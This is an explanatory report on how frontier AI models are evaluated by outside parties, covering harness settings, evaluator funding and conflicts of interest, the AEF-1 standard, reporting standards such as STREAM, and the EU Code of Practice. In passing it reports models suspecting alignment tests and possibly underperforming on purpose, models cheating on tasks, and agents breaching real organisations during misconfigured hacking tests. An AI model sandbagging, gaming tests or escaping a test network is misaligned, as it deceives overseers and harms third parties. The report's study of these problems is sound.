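The token limit can affect a score as much as the harness does. When UK AISI raised the limit in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe a score that is still rising at the limit as a lower bound. It also asks them to report the expected cost of a success when a model can try repeatedly. If each attempt costs $50 and 5% succeed, a success costs about $1,000, which many attackers could afford despite the low success rate.

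Evaluators should also check for five problems that can invalidate a result, and report how any confirmed cases affected the score. The model may have exploited a shortcut, refused the task, seen the answers before or underperformed on purpose, or the task itself may be broken. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by letting it know that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The correct answers are reassuring, but less so than if the model had suspected nothing.

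The playbook's advice is sensible, but it comes from a company with a stake in the scores. Asking for the strongest harness is the cautious choice when testing for dangerous abilities, but it also raises the scores that a company will advertise. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. Its July article also recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use OpenAI's preferred settings. A rival could reasonably object to that recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the playbook's own rule for comparisons.

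OpenAI has not always reported its own tests in this detail. According to TNW, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University looked in Astra's system card for the method behind an internal test for invented facts and could not find even the number of questions. Archived copies of the launch announcement show that five scores changed after publication, including Astra's result on that test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

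### Faults that publication exposes and faults that a panel exposes

Publishing the test and having blind experts grade the work reveal different problems.

| Fault | Published tasks, settings and transcripts | Blind expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work | Visible to anyone who reads the tests | Visible if the panel also grades rejected work |
| Tests accept poor work | Visible only if a skilled reader examines the work | Visible |
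| The model cheated | Usually visible in its actions | Mostly hidden, because the finished work can look normal |
| The harness held the model back | Visible, and others can rerun the test | Hidden |
| An LLM judge is biased | Others can regrade with a different judge, but still need a human standard | Visible, if the panel's own tastes are sound |
| The scoring rule is too generous or too harsh | Visible, and others can recalculate | Hidden if the panel only picks winners |

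Published transcripts and blind panels work best when applied to the same runs. A panel can measure s and f by grading a random sample of accepted and rejected work without knowing the original verdicts. The transcripts then show whether a high f comes from carelessness or cheating. METR's study of maintainers came close to this, using runs that Epoch AI had collected for its own benchmarking.

Outsiders can interpret a score without seeing every task. ARC Prize keeps its semi-private games hidden, but it described both harnesses and published every result, so readers could understand the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. METR showed how much its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on one rule. Evaluators can disclose such details without contaminating a test, and a score published without them deserves little weight.

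Faults in the grader are harder to deal with when the evaluation is kept secret. A developer that saw only its model's final score on SWE-bench Verified might have blamed the model for failures that the tests caused. METR's three horizons present a similar problem, because a reader who doubts METR's judgement about which runs were cheating would need to see the runs to check it.

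## Who pays and selects the evaluator

METR's judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is easier to accept if METR doesn't gain from reaching one conclusion over another. Anyone can check a Lean proof, so the evaluator's independence hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for an embedded assessment whose evidence stays inside the company, because outsiders have to rely on the evaluator's word.

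*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test covers appearances as well as actual bias, because outsiders can learn about an evaluator's ties but not its motives.

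### Five ways to influence an evaluator

A developer can gain influence over an evaluator through:

- Payment. The evaluator earns fees from the developer, or sells it something else.
- Selection. The developer decides who assesses it, when, and whether anyone does.
- Staff ties and equity. The people doing the work used to work for the developer, hope to in future, own its shares or have friends there.
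- Future access. The evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model.
- Control over conclusions. The developer can delay, edit or block what the evaluator publishes.

Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron is the classic warning about how payment can compromise an evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen could have lost those consulting fees as well as its audit fee if it had reported the fraud.

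An evaluator that refuses fees is still exposed to the other four kinds of influence. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and marks each one on its website as a partnership or as done without company involvement. Of the 22 assessments listed, only three had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or the Qwen series. METR needed a developer's cooperation for the other 19, so a developer that disliked its findings could hurt it by refusing to cooperate again.

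Developers can decide whether to use an outside evaluator at all. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge when that is. Developers also set the timetable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a policy officer at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

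Employees who talk to evaluators can also come under pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear can keep information from evaluators, even those who are free to publish whatever they learn.

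### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

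The trial covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent technicians to some plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
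4. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the share in back-checks was 59%. At least 52% of plants were therefore passing on false readings. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had measured honestly.

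Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most.

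The trial can't show which change produced the effect, because every treated plant received all of them. A reform that copied only the central fund might achieve much less, especially if nobody checked the auditors' readings.

### How far the result applies to AI

The Gujarat finding that applies most readily to AI evaluation is that the same auditor can report differently depending on who selects, pays and checks them. Gujarat's auditors had professional credentials to protect, but these did not keep their reports truthful. AI developers choose among evaluators that depend on a public reputation for honesty, and these evaluators may be more scrupulous than Gujarat's auditors were, but their reputation may not be enough to keep their reports truthful.

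Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so a plant could not turn away its assigned auditor. According to NPR, no law currently requires AI developers to admit outside evaluators, so developers can refuse them. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluting plants, which gave them a reason to clean up once the audit reports became accurate. An AI company that gets a bad report may face only embarrassment.

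The third difference is that a technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. A second evaluator can recheck a benchmark score in a similar way if they have the tasks, the harness and the same version of the model. Rechecking works poorly for a judgement such as "the monitors would catch a model that tried to deceive them", because two honest assessors could disagree about it.

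Back-checks also need penalties to deter leniency. Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator $1 million in later contracts and an independent team rechecks one report in five. Leniency is then unprofitable only if getting caught costs the evaluator more than $5 million, since 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million. A small evaluator may not have that much money, so the penalty would have to be something like losing the right to carry out assessments. That penalty requires an accrediting body, and it works only if the team doing the recheck can distinguish leniency from an honest difference of opinion.

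Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors able to take the same readings. NPR reports an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and only some of them have the skills to test for biological weapons or deception. A lottery could still choose among the qualified organisations that have no conflict of interest.

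### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath problems

The FrontierMath case involved payment, access and control over disclosure. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Under their agreement, Epoch AI could not disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3.

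On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed the change until January 2025, when a contractor who had worked on the project complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's support. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have taken part had they known.

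Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, accepted much of the criticism. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and it had not named the company. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians about the funding. He also said that OpenAI, which could see a large share of the problems and solutions, had agreed verbally not to train on them.

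Outsiders can't check whether a company kept a verbal agreement. Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, said he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. His caution was justified, because OpenAI had run the test itself on problems it had paid for and could read.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to be open with future contributors about funding and access. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though a set that small can show that a model's score is inflated only if the inflation is large.

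When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's does not show that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch AI used a later version of the problem set, the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a stronger harness. Such differences are common when someone reruns a developer's test, but the undisclosed funding had given people a reason to suspect cheating.

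OpenAI's money paid for a difficult test that might not have existed otherwise. The more damaging term was the ban on disclosing the funding, because contributors couldn't consider it when deciding whether to take part, and readers couldn't discount the score for it. Epoch AI could have accepted the same money on the condition that it could name OpenAI as the funder from the start.

### How evaluators pay their way

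Evaluators have since become more explicit about money, and their funding has grown. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month. It had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

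The table compares the main arrangements.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it needs from the developer | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk assessments | METR, from its own funds | Model access and free tokens | Shares a building with some AI company staff; some personal relationships |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI | Computing power, devices, workspace and approval of its staff | A larger assessment planned for 2027 |
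| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Governments | Voluntary access to unreleased models; none for open-weight models | Governments' own interests in AI |

Transluce and METR both refuse payment for assessments but accept help in kind. Free tokens spent on testing a model create a smaller conflict of interest than a fee because they don't enrich anyone, but they still save the evaluator money it would otherwise have to raise. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR wrote that free use of companies' products and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

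Accenture has a greater potential conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so a damaging safety report could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. Accenture's size reduces the problem somewhat, because it depends less on any one client than a small evaluator would. Anthropic did not answer CNBC's questions, but it had written in its announcement that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

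Government institutes take no fees, but that does not give them a right to test models. US AISI, the predecessor of CAISI, chose Scale AI as a commercial partner. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, published by Scale AI, described the testing as voluntary and said model builders could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Scale AI also did business with developers, so it had a commercial conflict of interest even though its sponsor was public.

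Evaluators funded by donors can also have ties to AI companies. Bak-Coleman traces the funders and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with the same structure. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it will do the most good and has become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

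This money could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company gains from reassuring reports, while one who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman's map shows that the ties exist but doesn't show that they changed any finding. He argues that appearances matter anyway, because oversight is legitimate only if the public trusts it.

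AI companies and their evaluators draw on the same small group of experts. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that competent evaluators will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with a past connection would remove many of the people who know how a frontier model is trained. A sensible rule would therefore bar people with the worst conflicts of interest and require the rest to disclose theirs.

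### AEF-1, clause by clause

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to write such a rule. Its standard, AEF-1, published on 4 December 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*), so evaluators wrote the rules they are now asking to be judged by. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) tests the clauses against real cases and finds gaps in most of them.

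Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The clause would rule out an evaluator that the developer owns, but it does not mention control by the developer's rivals, who could gain from a harsh report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to a company with a competing product as a conflict of interest. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

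Goodfire, for example, is now an assessor at OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. The investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does. If Anthropic still holds the shares, section 2.4(3) of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but section 2.2 would not stop the assessment.

Section 2.4 of the checklist requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This is broad enough to cover almost anything, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. Bak-Coleman argues that the more specific questions that follow miss many family ties, and imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in the developer to his sister before assessing it. None of the specific questions would reveal this, although an honest evaluator would surely mention it under the general clause.

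Section 2.4(5) asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of evaluators with ties to AI developers. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's report covering OpenAI and three other companies, and the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job. Someone who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

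In the first case, METR answered "No" on the checklist but described the job talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The question did not require METR to mention them. The clause is still too narrow, since a less candid evaluator could have given the same "No" without disclosing the talks. A question about the past four years and any pending offers would cover most of what the clause misses, with little extra effort.

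AEF-1 also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, but SecureBio disclosed the shortage under the standard, so the public can give the assessment less weight.

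The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The letter says that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, which also rules out rivals of the company being evaluated. Evaluators should not have other significant business with these companies or accept rewards that depend on their findings. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Based on NPR's account of its business with Anthropic, Accenture would have difficulty meeting the condition on other significant business.

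The letter is not binding, and evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily. An evaluator that insists on the conditions may lose the work to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

### A common fund for assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company selects or directly pays its own. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For investments of $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. A few such contributions would exceed what METR raised in its record six months.

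An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors, approve their methods and replace assessors after they had worked with the same company for a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by bringing its members together and providing the initial funding.

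The fund would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat reform, central payment and outside selection. It has no equivalent of the back-checks, although Koivula and Tlaie want a second person to review important decisions. Back-checks of benchmark scores would be fairly cheap to add. The fund could pay a second team to rerun a random tenth of all tests, without telling the first team which ones.

Koivula and Tlaie warn that competitors who pool money may break antitrust law, which is one reason they want an independent body to manage the money. Also, as long as contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a harsh report, and the remaining members may hesitate to fund investigations that drive others out. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it would need legislation.

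A common fund would prevent any single developer from buying a favourable report, but the companies might all still prefer approved methods that are quick and undemanding. If their industry body creates the fund and chooses its first managers, it could set the fund up to favour such methods from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

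Funding alone would not guarantee access to a company's models either. If the fund selected an assessor the developer disliked, the developer could allow only four days of testing through a narrow interface. Replacing assessors regularly would also have drawbacks, since each new team would have to learn the company's systems and more outsiders would see its secrets.

Government money would remove the companies' power to withdraw funding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that government and philanthropic funders expand testing outside the developers. But a government can cut an evaluator's budget when it dislikes a finding, and may want its own country's companies to do well. Evaluators face some pressure whoever funds them, which is another reason to use several with different funders.

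### When the evaluator makes the mistake

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still be careless. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked business and government websites in 2026 while being tested on their hacking ability. In several cases, the testers had set up the test incorrectly, so a model that should have been confined to a practice network could reach real systems.

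Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Irregular, a security company, had run some of the tests under contract. The public learned of the contractor's errors from Anthropic, its client, more than three months after the earliest tests.

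A client has mixed motives for making such a disclosure, because its own model did the damage but it can blame the contractor's set-up. The contractor has even less reason to disclose, since it risks its reputation and the contract. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing, but a system that relies on clients to disclose will miss cases where both client and contractor prefer to stay silent.

The errors also cast doubt on the test results. A model that leaves the practice network is no longer doing the task the evaluator designed, so its score may not measure what the report says it does.

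Conflict-of-interest rules would not have prevented this, because a misconfigured network is equally dangerous whoever paid for it. A separate team could try to reach the outside world from the test environment before a model runs there, and check the network records afterwards. Evaluators could also be required to report a breach to the victims and an outside body within days, whether or not the developer agrees. Aviation and medicine have long had similar reporting duties, which apply to inspectors and laboratories as well as the firms they serve.

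## What evaluators must disclose and what they may withhold

A duty to report breaches would not settle how much detail the reports should contain, and the same question applies to test results. A complete account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and one of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would let others repeat it. Some details would mainly help the developer's competitors. But an evaluator who leaves all of this out may publish little more than a verdict that outsiders cannot assess.

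### Canada's case for openness by default

In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can. At a minimum, it wants them to report:

- The purpose. Evaluators should say which ability or risk they are testing and what kind of use the test represents. A result for an ordinary user who asks once says little about an attacker who rephrases the same request hundreds of times.
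- The method. This covers how they calculated the score, what the dataset contains and when they created it. If an LLM judge graded the answers, they should give its version and prompt, and say how far people checked its work.
- The model. They should name the exact version and any settings that could affect the result, such as the temperature.
- The limits. They should give confidence intervals and known sources of error, and say whether scores are now so high that the test no longer separates good models.
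- Conflicts of interest. They should describe their relationship with the developer.

The institute illustrates the need for confidence intervals with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

Evaluators can make such a comparison more precise without revealing the questions, by publishing which numbered questions each model got right. If the two models had answered different sets of 100 questions, the margin of error on the 4-point gap would be about 10 points. If they had answered the same 100 questions, with seven that only the rival got right and three that only the first model got right, the margin would be about 6 points, because the 90 questions that both got right or both got wrong would no longer add noise.

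The institute would let evaluators withhold three kinds of material, and suggests what to publish in its place:

- Dangerous questions and answers, such as those about weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators should explain how they built and checked the dataset, and can add invented examples.
- Methods of getting round a model's safeguards. The public should get a general description, while the developer or a government institute can get the details.
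- Test questions that could contaminate later models. Evaluators should keep back a large proportion, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. How large remains an open question.

This list does not include trade secrets, which matters because withholding a company's prompting technique may protect only the company, while withholding a pathogen's name protects the public. Readers need to know which of these reasons explains a gap in a report.

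The institute also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need a full description of a weakness to repair it. Double-blind testing makes it harder to give developers that description, since they never see the prompts. The scheme relies on the evaluator to judge what is too dangerous to publish, and an evaluator with a reason to please the developer could withhold material that is safe to publish. An outside body that sees the withheld material can guard against this.

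### What the international network tells evaluators to record

Nobody can check withheld material later unless the evaluator kept it. A network of government AI institutes devotes much of its first best-practice document to record-keeping. The network has ten members, including Canada, Japan, the EU, the UK and the US, and completed the document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

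*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests graded by a program or an LLM judge. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and record the model version, the company that served the model, the code version and all settings. Evaluators should also note whether safeguards were on and report any signs that the model identified the task as a possible test.

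Evaluators should also record the prompts and settings they tried and discarded. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result will overstate how well the model does on new questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and 20–30% for the reported score.

That division works poorly on a small secret test. If an evaluator has 100 questions and reports the score on 25 of them, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. Evaluators with small tests would do better to adjust the set-up using questions from outside the test.

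An evaluator could follow most of this advice without publishing any logs. The document also does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. Those tests often produce the most sensitive evidence, so evaluators need other guidance on how to report them.

### STREAM, a standard for reports on secret tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies in writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

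| Part of the report | What it must state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who the imagined attacker is, what help they need, which scores would suggest that the model can or can't provide it, and one sample question with an answer |
| Test and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and either the human graders' qualifications and agreement or the LLM judge's identity and accuracy |
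| Elicitation (how testers drew out the model's abilities) | The version tested, active safeguards, prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on computing |
| Results | Typical or best scores, confidence intervals, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores, with the people's expertise, time and tools, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, the likely effect of future improvements, the time available for review and any disagreements |

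Most of these facts reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact a sample question that asks for help modifying a pathogen. They remove the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but keep the structure of the request and the approximate length of the missing passages. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A biologist can still judge roughly what the test requires.

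A developer that can't safely publish a required detail can show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for it in the report. STREAM allows this for proprietary methods as well as hazards, so it is more accommodating to companies than the Canadian list. The arrangement works only if the third party says what it examined, because "an outside expert reviewed our methods" could describe a week spent with the full transcripts or a one-hour phone call.

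STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see the problem. The standard also requires everything to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

### How three reports from 2025 fared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. The researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

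The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report, so the companies could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another.

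None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may omit details of elicitation because they could help attackers or have commercial value, but readers of the reports could not tell which reason applied.

The missing details could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation, but its readers would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

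Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, performing about as well as experts has very different implications for safety than improving on an earlier model.

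Anthropic's report included results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report included no sample questions, so readers could not tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

Reed and colleagues caution that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, and they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers and found some of the kind of detail that had been missing, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts. It did not score the reports against STREAM, so it can't show how much they had improved.

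### Rewriting a bare claim

Suppose a system card contains this sentence: "The model does not meet our threshold for assistance with biological weapons." A specialist can't tell what the threshold is, how the developer tested the model or how close the result was. The following version, in which all the facts are invented, covers most of what STREAM requires:

> We are concerned about someone with a biology degree, a small budget and little laboratory experience who tries to produce a known virus. This person would probably need help when experiments fail, so we tested whether the model can diagnose faults in laboratory work. Four virologists wrote 120 open-ended questions, and two others checked the answers. A typical question describes a failed attempt to grow [redacted], lists six observations and asks for the likeliest cause and a way to confirm it. We tested the release version with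 its refusals and filters removed, giving it web search and up to 200,000 tokens per question. We developed our prompts on 40 other questions. Two virologists graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They agreed on 86% of the answers (kappa 0.72), and a third virologist settled the rest. The model got 41% right on single attempts (95% confidence interval 32% to 50%) and 53% (44% to 62%) when we counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. Fifteen other virologists, who each spent a day on 24 of the questions with the same search tool, averaged 62%. Before the test, we told a government institute that we would treat the threshold as met if the upper end of the interval for single attempts reached 55%, and it reached 50%. Our biosecurity team had nine working days to consider the results before release, and one member thought the rule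 should apply to five attempts. The institute read all the questions, our full prompts and 60 randomly chosen answers with their grades. It confirms that the questions test the stated skill and that this description is accurate. It takes no position on our threshold, and we did not pay it.

A specialist can now challenge the conclusion by pointing out that the developer's rule counts single attempts, while a real attacker can ask five times. Under a rule based on five attempts, the upper end of the interval would be 62% and the model would meet the threshold. The developer could reply that a novice who receives five diagnoses may not recognise the right one. Outsiders can join this argument about the threat without seeing the test questions.

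Readers still can't check the answer key or judge whether the virus in the questions is a sensible choice. They have to rely on the institute for that, but they know what it read and what it did not endorse.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest in making outside checks a general expectation. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it brings a "presumption of conformity", according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August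 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Signatories to the Code with the most advanced models must have qualified, independent external evaluators test them, in addition to running their own tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory can skip the external test if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

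Both exemptions could be broad. Deciding that a new model is as safe as an old one requires the kind of judgement that an outside evaluator is supposed to check. And because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, a company that starts looking shortly before a release may honestly report that nobody is available. During the drafting, industry lobbyists asked for outside assessment to be entirely voluntary, arguing that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing.

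Like the Canadian institute, the Code divides disclosure by audience. A signatory sends its full safety report to the EU's AI Office before release, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an overview by the law firm BCLP. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, a phrase quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. AI Frontiers would prefer full publication with only the dangerous information removed, but considers the summaries a significant improvement on current practice. A high-level description could still be as uninformative as the bare claim about biological weapons, and then only the AI Office would know the details.

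### How much access the Code requires

The Code says evaluators must have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes an access level for each of these standards:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
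| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's reasoning and versions without safety training | Basic facts about training data and the company's own tests, plus details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the evaluator's data | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

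The levels are the researchers' interpretation, not the Commission's. The researchers suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for models with large gains in ability. They argue that companies could already provide AL2 safely, and cite STREAM as evidence that companies can describe their own tests thoroughly without creating security risks.

The researchers' reading may be too lenient, because the Future of Life Institute lists activations and gradients among the Code's examples of adequate access. Grey-box access can include a limited view of activations, but evaluators need white-box access to see them in full or to see gradients. The researchers reserve white-box access for AL3 because, as far as they could tell, outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model.

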